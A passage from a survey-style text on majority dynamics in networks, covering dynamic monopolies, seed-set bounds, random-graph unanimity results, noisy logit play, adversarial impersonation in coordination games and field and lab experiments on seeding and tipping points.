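The two-step limit depends on two-way links. In the circle of three players who copy one another, a single 1 moves around the circle and the network repeats every three rounds. The limit also fails when a single player follows a different rule. Haslegrave and Cannings show that cycles can then have any length. If no two neighbours of that player are linked, only lengths 1, 2 and 4 are possible. If that player follows the minority of its neighbours, the possible lengths are 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10.

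### Eighteen starters for a network of any size

If a set of starters brings every player to 1 while free to switch, it would also do so if an outsider held it on 1, since holding the starters can only add adopters. But a set that succeeds when held can fail when its members are free to switch. The table shows three sets of four starters in the eight-player network when all players move at once and tied players keep their action.

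| On 1 at the start | If held | If free to switch |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b2, b3 | Everyone adopts | Everyone is on 0 after two rounds |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | Everyone adopts | The network alternates forever |
| a1, a4, b1, b2 | Everyone adopts | Everyone is on 1 after two rounds |

In the last row, the bridge players a4 and b1 each see two adopters among four neighbours and keep action 1 on the tie. Players a1 and b2 drop to 0 in the first round, but the other four switch to 1 in the same round and win them back in the next. (Three starters are too few, because a tied player on 0 stays there, and this network needs four seeds under strict majority even when they are permanent.)

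Peleg asked how small such a set, called a dynamic monopoly, can be. Berger proved that its size need not grow with the network. For every number $n$, there is a network with more than $n$ players in which 18 starters win over everyone.

Berger begins with a network of fewer than 50 players. The construction keeps the 18 starters and one other player, called $q$, and makes as many copies as desired of each remaining player. A thousand copies of each give more than 27,000 players. All copies of a player see the same actions and so behave alike. Berger chose the network so that copying doesn't change the majorities that the starters and $q$ see. Play therefore follows the same course however many copies there are, and everyone is playing 1 after 20 rounds.

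Fifteen of the 18 starters drop to 0 in the first round, but all 18 are on 1 after the second. By monotonicity, everyone on 1 after one round is also on 1 after three, and so on, so a player who is on 1 in any round is on 1 again two rounds later. Berger calls this blinking, and every player in the network starts to blink by the second round.

The permanent gains come from ties. Suppose that at least half of a player's neighbours are on 1 permanently. The player blinks, so it plays 1 in one of the next two rounds. It then stays on 1, because at least half of its neighbours are always on 1 and a tied player keeps its current action. Without blinking, a tied player on 0 would stay on 0. Three starters never leave 1, and three more starters and $q$ are on 1 permanently from the second round. From these seven, permanent adoption spreads through the network one player at a time, as in an adoption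 order under weak majority.

The result does not depend on how ties are settled. Berger gives every player a twin, links the twins of neighbours to each other, and links each player to its own twin if it has an even number of neighbours. Everyone then has an odd number of neighbours, and since twins act alike, a player's twin stands in for the player's own previous action. So 36 starters are enough under any tie rule. However, Berger also proves that no finite group of starters can win over an infinite network.

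*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* uses these networks to show that majority voting among neighbours can destroy information. Suppose each player's initial opinion is right with probability 60%, independently of the others. In a large population, the majority of the initial opinions is almost certainly right. But in Berger's networks, all 18 starters are wrong with probability $0.4^{18}$, about seven in 100 million, and then everyone ends up wrong. This probability is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the network grows. (The survey gives a much larger figure, because it takes the probability of a wrong opinion to be $1-\delta$ where its own definitions make it $\tfrac12-\delta$.)

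### When adopters must outnumber the others three to one

A stricter rule makes such small sets impossible. Suppose a player chooses 1 only if its neighbours on 1 outnumber those on 0 by more than three to one. Berger proves that $k$ starters can then bring every player to 1 only if the network has fewer than $k^2$ players.

The proof uses boundary links, but it can't count them around the current adopters, who may drop back. It follows the set $S$ of players who have been on 1 in two consecutive rounds at some point so far. This set can only grow. Let

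$$Q = |S| + (\text{number of links between } S \text{ and the other players}).$$

**$Q$ starts below $k^2$.** After the first round, $S$ consists of the $s$ starters who stayed on 1. Each of them has at most $k-s$ neighbours among the other starters. It also has fewer than $k-1$ neighbours among the non-starters, because these must be outnumbered by its neighbours among the starters. So $Q$ is less than $s + s(2k-s-1) = k^2-(k-s)^2$, which is at most $k^2$. (If no starter stayed on 1, $Q$ is zero.)

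**$Q$ never rises.** A player who joins $S$ has just chosen 1 twice in a row. More than three quarters of its neighbours were on 1 before each choice, so more than half were on 1 both times and are already in $S$. When the player joins, $|S|$ rises by one and the number of boundary links falls by at least one.

At consensus, $S$ contains all $n$ players and has no boundary links, so $Q = n$. Therefore $n < k^2$, so a network of 10,000 players needs at least 101 starters.

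Zehmakan refines the argument and proves that at any threshold $\alpha$ above 3/4, at least $2\alpha\sqrt n - 1$ starters are necessary. For 10,000 players and a threshold of 0.8, the bound is 159 starters, and in one network of this size 200 are enough. That network has 200 players who are all linked to one another, each with 49 leaves of its own. If those 200 start on 1, each sees 199 adopters among its 248 neighbours, just over 80%, so it stays on 1 while the leaves join. No such bound exists with permanent seeds, as the star shows.

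Zehmakan leaves open whether a bound of order $\sqrt n$ also holds for thresholds between 1/2 and 3/4. Berger's paper already rules it out just above 1/2. If the required ratio of adopters to non-adopters is above 1 but below 257/256, then for every $j$ above 5 there is a network of more than $2^j$ players that $30(j-5)+36$ starters win over. For $j = 20$, 486 starters win over more than a million players.

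These constructions rely on players with very different numbers of neighbours. If everyone has four neighbours, a small set of starters can't succeed. Even permanent seeds must make up at least a third of the players when ties don't lead to adoption, and the share rises to at least half if the seeds are not permanent but none may drop back. To stay on 1, each starter can have at most two neighbours on 0, so $s$ starters have at most $2s$ links to the other players. Each of the $n-s$ other players adopts only after three of its neighbours have, so there are at most $n-s$ links among these players. At least $2(n-s)$ of their links must then lead to starters, which gives $s \ge n/2$. *Dynamic Monopolies in Reversible Bootstrap Percolation* (2018) proves the general bound for any even number of neighbours and shows that a grid whose opposite edges are joined comes close to it.

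### Random starting opinions

Another line of research, on *majority dynamics*, doesn't choose the starters. Every player starts with one of two opinions, then all players repeatedly adopt the majority opinion among their neighbours, keeping their own if there is a tie. The network is usually random, where each pair of players is linked with probability $p$, so players have about $pn$ neighbours on average.

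In such networks, a tiny lead can decide the outcome. Tran and Vu (2023) proved that when $p = 1/2$, a side that starts with $n/2+5$ members wins over everyone with probability at least 90%, whatever the population size. They call this the "power of few".

Sparser networks require a larger lead. Suppose one side starts with $n/2+\Delta$ members. Tran and Vu (2023) prove in *The "Power of Few" Phenomenon* that in large sparse networks this side almost certainly wins over everyone if $p\Delta \ge 10$ and $p$ is at least slightly above $\ln n/n$. Below that density, some players typically have no neighbours and never change their opinion. In a population of a million with 1,000 neighbours each, $\Delta = 10{,}000$ is enough, which is a split of 51% to 49%. Tran and Vu conjecture that a lead of order $1/\sqrt p$ would be enough.

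The lead grows because each player's neighbours are a random sample of the population. On average, the sample contains $2p\Delta$ more members of the leading side than of the other, while chance moves this difference by about $\sqrt{pn}$ either way. The lead therefore raises a player's chance of joining the leading side by roughly $p\Delta/\sqrt{pn}$. Over $n$ players, this multiplies the lead by about $\sqrt{pn}$. If each player has 1,000 neighbours, the lead grows about thirtyfold per round. Once it is a sizeable share of the population, the smaller side collapses within a few rounds.

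If every player picks an opinion by tossing a coin, one side usually leads by a margin of order $\sqrt n$. Several results address how many neighbours players need for this lead to produce unanimity. Benjamini and colleagues proved in 2014 that an average of order $\sqrt n$ is enough for unanimity with probability at least 0.4, and later work raised that probability close to 1. Kim and Tran (2022), in *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs*, lowered the requirement to roughly $n^{1/3}$ by following the lead through two rounds instead of one. Jaffe (2025), in *A new bound in Majority Dynamics on Random Graphs*, removed the remaining logarithmic factor, so that an edge probability of $p \ge \lambda n^{-2/3}$ suffices for a large enough constant $\lambda$. Ignoring constants, these results reduce the average number of neighbours needed in a population of a million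 from 1,000 to 100.

Following the lead for longer is hard because opinions after the first round depend on the links, so a player's neighbours are no longer a fresh random sample. Goel and Sah (2026), in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, solved this by grouping players by their full opinion history. At each step they reveal only how many neighbours each player has in each group, which is enough to determine the next round. They prove that, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, an average of $n^{\varepsilon}$ neighbours is enough for unanimity, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. With $n^{1/4}$ neighbours on average, ten rounds suffice. Benjamini and colleagues had conjectured near-unanimity whenever the average number of neighbours grows without limit. This remains open when the average grows more slowly than every power of $n$.

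If the number of neighbours does not grow with the network, disagreement can persist. Benjamini and colleagues prove that it almost certainly does in large random networks where everyone has four neighbours. One obstacle to consensus is a ring of players who all start with the same opinion. Each always has at least two of its four neighbours in agreement, so none ever changes. Play can also end in a two-step cycle. Tran and Vu simulated 10,000 players who started exactly evenly split. When players had about nine neighbours on average, nearly every run ended in such a cycle, with the two sides almost equal, but hardly any did when the average was 14 or more.

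Players can also reach unanimity when they move one at a time. In *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs* (Mohan and Prałat, 2023), one random player updates at each step, and each player's initial opinion is right with a fixed probability above 1/2. In sparse but connected random networks, everyone almost certainly ends up with the right opinion.

This is consistent with the finding that well-connected random networks need large seed sets. The "few" in Tran and Vu's result are the members a side has beyond half of the population. A seed set starts with everyone else opposed, so if $k$ starters face $n-k$ players on 0 and $k$ is well below $n/2$, the 0 side has the lead.

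The same theory shows that choosing the starters carefully hardly helps. Kim and Tran point out that once a side has about $n/2 + C\sqrt{n/p}$ members, for a suitable constant $C$, it wins no matter which players are in it. By symmetry, any set of fewer than $n/2 - C\sqrt{n/p}$ starters loses. As a share of the population, this threshold is $1/2 - C/\sqrt{pn}$, which approaches one half as the average number of neighbours grows.

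## What if players sometimes err?

Until now, every player has chosen a best response. Real people sometimes pick the worse action, and presumably do so less often when it costs them more. The *logit rule* models this. If playing 1 instead of 0 would raise a player's payoff by $\Delta$, the player chooses 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures precision. At $\beta=0$ the player tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows the rule approaches best response with random choice at ties. At $\beta=3$, a player makes an error that costs 1 with probability 4.7%, one that costs 2 with probability 0.25%, and one that costs 3 with probability 0.012%.

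Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, brought this rule into the study of games on networks. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces its history in psychology and economics back to Thurstone in 1927. Engineers call the process "log-linear learning". *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) uses it to study how precision and network shape together affect coordination.

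### The potential gives the long-run probabilities

Suppose that one of the $r$ non-seeds, chosen at random, revises at each step, and that seeds never err. Take two states $x$ and $y$ that differ only in player $i$'s action, and let $U_i$ be that player's payoff. The network moves from $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta U_i(y)}}{e^{\beta U_i(x)}+e^{\beta U_i(y)}}.$$

The probability of the reverse move has the same denominator, so the ratio of the two is $e^{\beta(U_i(y)-U_i(x))}$. Since the potential $\Phi$ changes by exactly the mover's gain, this equals $e^{\beta(\Phi(y)-\Phi(x))}$. If each state has probability

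$$\pi(x) = \frac{e^{\beta\Phi(x)}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ the sum of $e^{\beta\Phi}$ over all states, then the flow from $x$ to $y$ equals the flow back, and the probabilities stay as they are. Errors make every state reachable from every other, so this is the only long-run distribution. Blume derives it for any network.

In the majority game, the potential is highest when there are no boundary links. In a connected network with at least one seed, this happens only when everyone adopts, because players who all match their neighbours must also match the seed. As $\beta$ grows, the long-run probability that everyone adopts approaches one, whether or not the seed set is sufficient.

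That result holds for a fixed network as errors become rare. If the error rate stays fixed while the network grows, a seed's influence may fade with distance. In a ring of 1,000 players with one seed and $\beta=3$, a player 20 places from the seed plays 1 only about 57% of the time. The whole ring almost never agrees, because an error can start a stretch of 0s in so many places. At $\beta=10$, the whole ring agrees 99.9% of the time.

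### A sufficient set saves time

With a1 and a2 as seeds in the eight-player network, play stalls at potential 12, with the a-group on 1 and the b-group on 0. To reach consensus, b1 might adopt by mistake at a cost of 2, followed by b2 at a cost of 1. Then b3 gains 1 by adopting and b4 gains 3. The potential goes through

$$12 \to 10 \to 9 \to 10 \to 13.$$

Every route includes the fall to 9 because at some point exactly two b-players must be on 1, and four links then join them to the two on 0.

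The probability of being at potential 9 instead of 12 includes a factor of $e^{-3\beta}$, so the average wait for consensus grows like $e^{3\beta}$. When $\beta$ is large, the average is about $2.5\,e^{3\beta}$ updates. It is about 22,000 updates at $\beta=3$ and more than 400,000 at $\beta=4$. To return from consensus to the stalled state, the potential must fall by 4 instead of 3, so in the long run consensus is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely as the stalled state, or about 20 times at $\beta=3$.

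Two seeds are never enough in this network, but some pairs are much better than others. The table shows the results at $\beta=3$ when only the seeds start on 1.

| Seeds | Fall to cross | Average updates to consensus | Long-run share of time at consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | 3 | about 22,000 | 95% |
| a1, b2 | 1 | about 90 | over 99.9% |
| a1, a2, b2 | 0 | under 30 | over 99.9% |

With one seed in each group, a single error costing 1 can start adoption in either group. Once that group has adopted, the other follows without further errors. If players always play exact best responses, seeding a1 and b2 converts nobody, while seeding a1 and a2 converts two players, so ranking the pairs by the number of adopters without errors would wrongly favor a1 and a2.

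Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, prove a general rule for how long consensus takes. Each starting state has a route to consensus with the smallest fall below the starting potential. If $h$ is the largest of these falls over all starting states, the wait from the worst start grows like $e^{\beta h}$. They also show that, from the worst start, at least one route with the smallest fall never has a player switch back to 0. When $h=0$, such a route is the monotone crusade of Durand and colleagues. A seed set is therefore sufficient exactly when the wait does not grow exponentially with $\beta$.

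In a complete network with an even number $n$ of players and $s \le n/2$ seeds, the fall has a simple formula. With $k$ adopters there are $k(n-k)$ boundary links, and this number peaks when half of the players have adopted. Starting from the seeds alone, the potential must fall by

$$\frac{n^2}{4}-s(n-s) = \left(\frac n2 - s\right)^2.$$

With 20 players, the fall is 81 with one seed, 25 with five, 1 with nine and zero with ten. If players occasionally err, a seed set that is one player short may therefore work almost as well as a sufficient one.

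### When the seeds' action pays less

With equal payoffs, one seed is enough to decide the long run. This changes if two players on 0 earn more from their link than two players on 1. Let these payoffs be $b$ and $a$, with $b>a$. Without seeds, everyone playing 0 has the highest potential. *Optimal Teaming for Coordination with Bounded Rationality via Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that the winner changes exactly at a threshold of one half. (It also concludes that the two consensus states are the only equilibria, but the split between the a-group and the b-group is another.)

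Seeds can reverse the ranking. Compare universal adoption with a state in which a group $T$ of non-seeds plays 0 and everyone else plays 1. Universal adoption earns $a$ on every link that touches $T$, while the other state earns $b$ on the links inside $T$ and nothing on those leaving it. Universal adoption is therefore the only state of highest potential exactly when, for every group $T$ of non-seeds with at least one link inside it,

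$$\frac ba \;<\; 1+\frac{\text{links leaving } T}{\text{links inside } T}.$$

In the eight-player network with seeds a1 and a2, the b-group resists most, with six links inside and one leaving. With small noise, universal adoption is the long-run state only if $b/a$ is below 7/6. If $b/a$ is 1.5, the long-run state is the split. Seeding a1 and b2 instead raises the limit to 13/7, and seeding a1, a2 and b2 raises it to 7/3.

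With those three seeds and $b/a=2$, the threshold is 2/3. The seeds are not sufficient at that threshold, but noise still favours universal adoption in the long run. Noise also favours universal adoption whenever a seed set is sufficient. In that case, a route leads from every state to universal adoption without lowering the potential, and the last adopter strictly gains, so universal adoption has the highest potential.

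### Seeds planted by an adversary

Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) study the same condition from the defender's side in *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems*. An adversary poses as an ordinary neighbour of $k$ players and always plays the action with the lower payoff. Brown et al. ask how much higher the other action's payoff must be for that action to survive in the long run.

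In a ring of $n$ players, the potential is $nb$ if everyone chooses the better action. If everyone chooses the adversary's action, the potential is $(n+k)a$ because the $k$ links to the adversary also count. The adversary can therefore win only if $b/a-1$ is below $k/n$. Brown and colleagues prove that spacing the $k$ links as evenly as possible achieves this limit. For example, influencing 20 evenly spaced players in a ring of 100 is enough if the better action's payoff is less than 20% higher.

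Brown and colleagues point out that checking their condition group by group takes exponential time for a general network. But when the seeds are given, a standard minimum-cut algorithm quickly finds the state of highest potential, because the potential is higher when neighbours match.

An adversary who picks new targets at random before every move can do better with fewer links. In a ring, the limit on $b/a-1$ is then 1/2 for any $k$ from 1 to $n-1$. With $a=1$ and $b=1+\alpha$, where $\alpha<1$, suppose first that everyone plays the better action. The error towards the adversary's action that sacrifices the least payoff is by a targeted player, who loses $2(1+\alpha)-1=1+2\alpha$. If everyone plays the adversary's action, the smallest loss from an error back is 2, by a player who is not targeted. After either error, the new action can spread along the ring without further errors. The adversary's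 action spreads when the next player happens to be targeted, and the better action spreads when the next player is not. The adversary's action is therefore favoured if $1+2\alpha<2$. More links speed up the takeover without changing this limit.

If the adversary can choose targets in response to the current state, three links raise the limit to $(n-1)/n$. *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) studies an adversary who can promote both actions to reduce the players' total payoff. On large rings, an adversary who can influence fewer than half of the players gains more from moving its links around than from knowing the network. Knowing the network helps more if the adversary can influence more than half.

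Extra links among the players protect them. If each player in a ring is linked to its $\ell$ nearest neighbours on either side, Paarporn and colleagues find that an adversary who doesn't know the network does no damage once $b/a-1$ is at least $1/\ell$. Even an adversary who influences every player adds only $n$ links in total, while the players have $\ell n$ links among themselves. An operator can also limit the damage by changing the players' payoffs, as in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (2019). *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (2020) examines the loss from designing a network against the wrong type of adversary.

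### Which networks make the wait long

In 1993 Glenn Ellison objected that long-run predictions matter little if the long run takes longer than anyone can wait. He compared two networks in which action 1 has a payoff advantage. In a complete network the wait is very long, because a large part of the population must err before anyone wants to follow. In a ring where everyone is linked to their $\ell$ nearest neighbours on either side, once a few adjacent players err, action 1 can spread without further errors. Montanari and Saberi show that the fall in potential in the ring is at most $4\ell^2$, counting each boundary link as one unit, however large the ring is. Peyton Young's more general condition requires that small groups can switch to action 1 in turn, each raising the potential once all its members have switched. If the groups have at most $g$ members, the fall is at most $g^2$.

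On a square grid, errors can restart a spread that has stalled. Let $a=6$ and $b=5$, so a player needs two adopters among its four neighbours. No finite seed set is sufficient at this threshold on an infinite grid. Six seeds on a diagonal fill a 6 by 6 square, and then the spread stops. If a player just outside the middle of a side adopts by mistake, the potential falls by 9. The other five players along that side can then adopt in turn, each raising the potential by 2, which completes a new row and leaves the potential 1 higher than before the error. Losing a row of six requires a fall of 10, more than the 9 needed to add one, so with rare errors the square is more likely to grow than shrink. A square of side five would more likely shrink, since it can lose a row after a fall of only 8. Physicists call growth from a large enough block *nucleation*.

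Montanari and Saberi show that the fall stays bounded as the network grows if players sit in a space of fixed dimension, have links only to others nearby, and get some minimum advantage from action 1. In random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the fall grows in proportion to the number of players, and the wait grows exponentially, unless the advantage is so large that one adopting neighbour is enough to make a player adopt. A grid with many long-distance links behaves the same way. In these networks, any large group of adopters has many boundary links, which explains both the large fall and the need for many seeds.

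These exponential waits arise when errors are rare. *The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) bounds the average time until a given share of players has adopted an innovation, for any network. Such a bound requires frequent errors and a large payoff advantage for the innovation, so that adoption tends to rise even from a low level. It does not cover the majority game, where neither action has a payoff advantage.

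### Errors that do not depend on their cost

Some models assume that a player errs with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, however much payoff the error loses. The wait for consensus then depends on how many errors are needed, not on how far the potential falls. In the eight-player network with seeds a1 and a2, one error by b2 is enough, since b1 can follow on a tie and b3 and b4 then want to adopt. The wait therefore grows like $1/\varepsilon$, even though the same error loses the most payoff and is the least likely under the logit rule.

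The two kinds of error can also favour different states. Suppose a star has four outer players, one of them seeded, with $a=1$ and $b=1.5$. The potential is 4.5 when the other four players are on 0, compared with 4 when everyone adopts. The logit rule therefore favours 0, by a factor of about 4.5 at $\beta=3$. With a fixed error rate, one error by the centre can start a switch in either direction. The switch succeeds if two of the three free outer players follow before the centre moves again. This has probability 1/2 in both directions, so as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the network spends half of its time near each state.

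Blume and Durlauf show in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models* that the formula based on the potential can fail even when players follow a logit rule. If players respond to the average payoff per neighbour, the formula holds only when everyone has the same number of neighbours. It fails for three players in a line, because the middle player puts half as much weight on each link as the outer players do. Players who differ in precision cause the same problem. The contrast in waiting times is less sensitive to the error rule. Montanari and Saberi find short waits on grids and exponential waits on networks with strong enough expansion for a wider class of error rules, including fixed error rates.

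Sufficient seed sets do not depend on the error rule in this way. Blume proves that as the probability of error goes to zero, the long-run distribution approaches a stationary distribution of the error-free process. If the network is connected and the seed set is sufficient, the only such distribution has every player adopting with probability 1.

Opolot and Azomahou consider players who all revise their actions at once and who, when they err, pick an action at random. They show that if an action can spread by best responses from a small group, it is the most likely long-run outcome as long as the error rate is below some level. Above that level, they see little point in targeting anyone, because the initial adopters are free to switch back and will soon try something else.

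## Do well-chosen seeds move real people?

Predicting the effect of a seed set requires a map of who is linked to whom and a fixed threshold for each person. The theory also assumes that people respond only to their neighbours' current choices and that seeds never change theirs. Researchers have tested these assumptions in villages, in laboratories and online. None of the experiments below used well-chosen seeds, held fixed, in a majority game on a network where position matters, so each tests only part of the theory.

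### Seed farmers in Malawi

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports the field trial closest to the theory. In 200 Malawian villages, the researchers worked with the Ministry of Agriculture to introduce pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used it the year before. Government advisers trained two seed farmers in each village, and only the method of choosing those two varied between villages.

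The researchers first asked more than 80% of households in every village whom they consulted about farming. They then simulated how knowledge would spread from different pairs of seeds. In 50 villages they chose the best pair for a threshold of about two informed contacts, and in another 50 the best pair for a threshold of about one. In a further 50 they again used a threshold of about two, but guessed the links from how close people lived to one another. In the last 50, the advisers picked the seeds as they normally would.

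With a threshold of two, the seeds need contacts in common, so both should be in the densely linked centre of the village. If the threshold is one, a single central seed is enough to reach the centre, so the other is more useful near the edge.

| Way of choosing the two seeds | Average contacts of each | Villages with another adopter, year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' usual choice | 13.3 and 9.8 | 42% | 54% |
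| Simulation, threshold of two | 17.5 and 13.4 | 67% | 85% |
| Simulation, threshold of one | 16.6 and 6.7 | 58% | 73% |
| Threshold of two, links guessed from distance | 9.5 and 6.3 | 53% | 73% |

(The percentages for the simulated choices adjust for differences between villages, and the third year covers only 141 villages.)

Choosing seeds for a threshold of two clearly beat the advisers' choice at getting pit planting started. It is unclear whether it also beat choosing seeds for a threshold of one, because a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good.

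Even in the most successful villages, only about 11% of farmers other than the seeds had adopted the practice after three years, compared with 7.5% in villages where advisers chose the seeds, and that difference could also be due to chance. The trial therefore shows that the choice of seeds affects whether a practice starts to spread, but adoption remained far from consensus.

The seeds' choices were not fixed either. Only 30% of them used pit planting in the first year, even though the researchers offered a gift worth $8 for doing so. The training fixed only their knowledge, and the threshold in the simulations counts informed contacts, whether or not those contacts have adopted. The setting also differed from a majority game because the threshold was a number of contacts instead of a share, and a farmer gains nothing by matching the neighbours. The gain comes from pit planting itself, which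 raised the trained farmers' yields by 44%.

Mapping every village is expensive, and in the villages with guessed links, the poor map led to less central seeds. Beaman and colleagues simulated a cheaper method, in which an adviser asks a few random farmers whom they talk to about agriculture and follows up the best-connected names. In the simulations, two interviews were enough to reach 73% of the adoption the best seeds would achieve.

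### Information, shared circumstances or thresholds?

People with many neighbours who adopt a behaviour often adopt it too, but this alone is weak evidence for thresholds. The review *Complex Contagions* (2017) cites a study in Mozambique in which farmers were more likely to grow a new crop if more of their contacts did. Farmers who know one another may also share soil, weather and buyers, any of which could lead them to grow the same crop.

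The Malawi trial accounts for shared circumstances through random assignment. The researchers knew whom each simulation would have picked in every village, including those where other farmers received the training. They could compare farmers who had the same kinds of contacts but differed in whether those contacts had been trained. In the first year, having two trained contacts instead of none raised the chance that a farmer had heard of pit planting by 8.4 percentage points, while having one raised it by only 0.2 points. In the second year, two trained contacts raised the chance of adoption by 3.9 points, and one raised it by 1.2 points.

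Ordinary spread of information might explain these differences, though shared soil can't. Suppose each trained contact independently gives a farmer the same small chance of learning about the method. Two contacts then have almost twice the effect of one, without any threshold. The published tests check only whether two contacts have more effect than one, which would be true with or without a threshold. Evidence for a threshold requires more than double the effect. In the first year, the effect on having heard of pit planting was more than double, but the published standard errors imply that the excess over double is less than two standard errors. For adoption, the excess is well within sampling error.

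Beaman and colleagues also argue for a threshold of two from the villages where no one adopted pit planting. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi had shown that if one contact is enough and people talk often, a few extra random seeds do more than careful targeting. Each year, about 18% of farmers reported discussing pit planting with a given trained seed. Beaman and colleagues calculate that even the conversations demonstrably caused by the training were enough for knowledge to spread widely from random seeds. In villages where advisers chose the seeds, their simulations predict some adoption by the second year in 85% of villages if the threshold is one and in fewer than half if it is two. The actual figure was 42%.

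Some of those apparent failures come from sampling. If each of the 24 surveyed households in a village adopted independently with a probability of 3.8%, the average in these villages, about 40% of the surveys would include no adopter. The actual share was 58%, so adoption was concentrated in certain villages. A threshold would produce that pattern, but so would differences in how well pit planting suits the local land.

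The evidence from Malawi suggests some need for reinforcement, but it doesn't establish a threshold of exactly two. It also concerns learning, and someone who has learned a method doesn't forget it when a neighbour gives it up. In a coordination game, by contrast, people should leave an action for the same reason they joined it. *Complex Contagions*, however, describes a service that people joined under the influence of others but quit independently, with no sign of a cascade.

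### A well-connected minority can win

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of shared circumstances because the experimenter draws the network and sets the payoffs. Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, placed 36 students on networks with about 101 links and gave them one minute to agree on red or blue. Students saw only their neighbours' colours and could switch at any time. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 agreed, and agreement on a given colour paid some students more than others, for example $1.25 against $0.75.

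In 27 of the 81 games, the 6, 9 or 14 players with the most neighbours earned more from one colour and everyone else earned more from the other. The students reached agreement in 24 of these games, always on the colour that paid the well-connected minority more. Most players began with the majority's colour, but the well-connected players then got them to switch.

These players had an incentive to hold out, but they were free to change colour. Even the student who earned the most accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55 games that ended in agreement. The task also differed from a majority game, because players earned nothing for matching most of their neighbours unless the whole network agreed. Because the minority always had the best-connected positions, we can't tell from the experiment how a badly placed minority of the same size would have done.

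The other 54 games split the students into two groups of 18 with opposite preferences. The students agreed in 14 of 18 games when most links ran between the groups, but in only 17 of 36 when links ran mainly within the groups or were balanced. This fits the theory, in which cohesive groups stop a colour from spreading. Kearns and colleagues noticed that students who could see the opposing preference tried the other colour sooner, an effect the theory doesn't include.

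A bar on each screen showed the share of links whose two ends had the same colour. This share is the majority game's potential divided by the number of links. As the theory would suggest, the students could not tell from the bar which colour was ahead.

The students may have chosen probabilistically rather than by a sharp threshold. Kearns and colleagues simulated players who pick each colour with probability proportional to its payoff times the share of neighbours on it. As under the logit rule, neighbours affect the probability of a choice but don't determine it. A player who earns $1.25 from blue and $0.75 from red, with a third of the neighbours on blue, would choose blue 45% of the time. The simulated players' times to reach agreement had a correlation of 0.60 with the students' times.

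### A minority that never wavers

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) did use a minority whose choice was fixed. They recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it, gaining $0.10 if the names matched and losing $0.10 if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters' confederates all switched to the same alternative and typed it in every round from then on.

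In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other members were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

Anyone could meet anyone, so the network was complete and the experiment could not show where to place seeds. The task was close to a majority game, because the most common name had the best chance of matching a random partner. If 24 players in a complete network always knew what everyone else was doing, 12 seeds would be necessary, but about six were enough in this experiment.

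The likely reason is that participants saw only one partner at a time. Centola and colleagues model each person as choosing the name that appeared most often among the last 12 partners' choices, a rule that predicted about 80% of the actual choices. Let $C$ be the share of confederates and $z$ the share of all choices that are the new name. Let $f(z)$ be the probability that the new name is in the majority among 12 random choices, with a coin toss for ties. After everyone's memory has turned over, the new name's share is about

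$$C + (1-C)\,f(z).$$

The new name keeps spreading as long as this is greater than $z$. The margin is smallest near $z = 0.32$, where about 10% of people happen to have seen the new name more often than the old one. The name spreads past this point if $C$ is above 24.2%, the same tipping point that Centola and colleagues found by simulating large populations.

The 25% tipping point therefore depends on how much people remember. If they remember four partners and break ties with a coin toss, the rule is equivalent to following the majority of three random people, and the tipping point falls to one ninth. If they remember 100 partners, it rises to about 40%, and with perfect information it would approach one half. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal. In their simulations on sparse networks, where each person has ten neighbours, the tipping point fell slightly but stayed above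 20%.

Real minorities can drift back to the majority view. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, with 456 Chinese students in 16 groups. The students answered social questions on a scale from 1 to 99, then revised their answers three times after seeing those of five others. In half the groups, the researchers picked about seven students with unusual but similar opinions and arranged for each to start out seeing the answers of three others from this minority and two other students.

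This slowed the minority's drift towards the majority and drew the majority closer to the minority. When the researchers also showed everyone mostly opinions like their own, the minority held together better but had less influence on the rest. Nobody earned anything for matching, so this was not a coordination game. But starters who are free to switch face a similar trade-off, because they need links both to one another and to the players they hope to win over.

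### Expectations can move the threshold

*Indirect social influence and diffusion of innovations* (Miranda, Pereda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people respond to others besides their direct neighbours. The study ran 21 sessions with 592 participants on a network of 31 positions, with computer players in any positions left empty. Four positions started on one colour and 27 on the other. Everyone earned more if the whole network agreed on the colour that started in the minority, and more still if it agreed quickly.

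When participants saw the colours of two direct neighbours, 84.5% had tried the minority colour by the third round. When they also saw two people two or three steps away, 88.8% had. Miranda and colleagues conclude that people two steps away have about two thirds of a direct neighbour's influence, and people three steps away about one third. But some of the increase may come from seeing four people's colours instead of two. The percentages also include anyone who tried the minority colour, even if they later switched back.

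The four starters were free to change colour, and participants were paid only if the whole network agreed. Copying neighbours can hardly explain how a colour spread from four positions to most of the network in just two rounds. More likely, participants saw which colour paid more and expected others to choose it.

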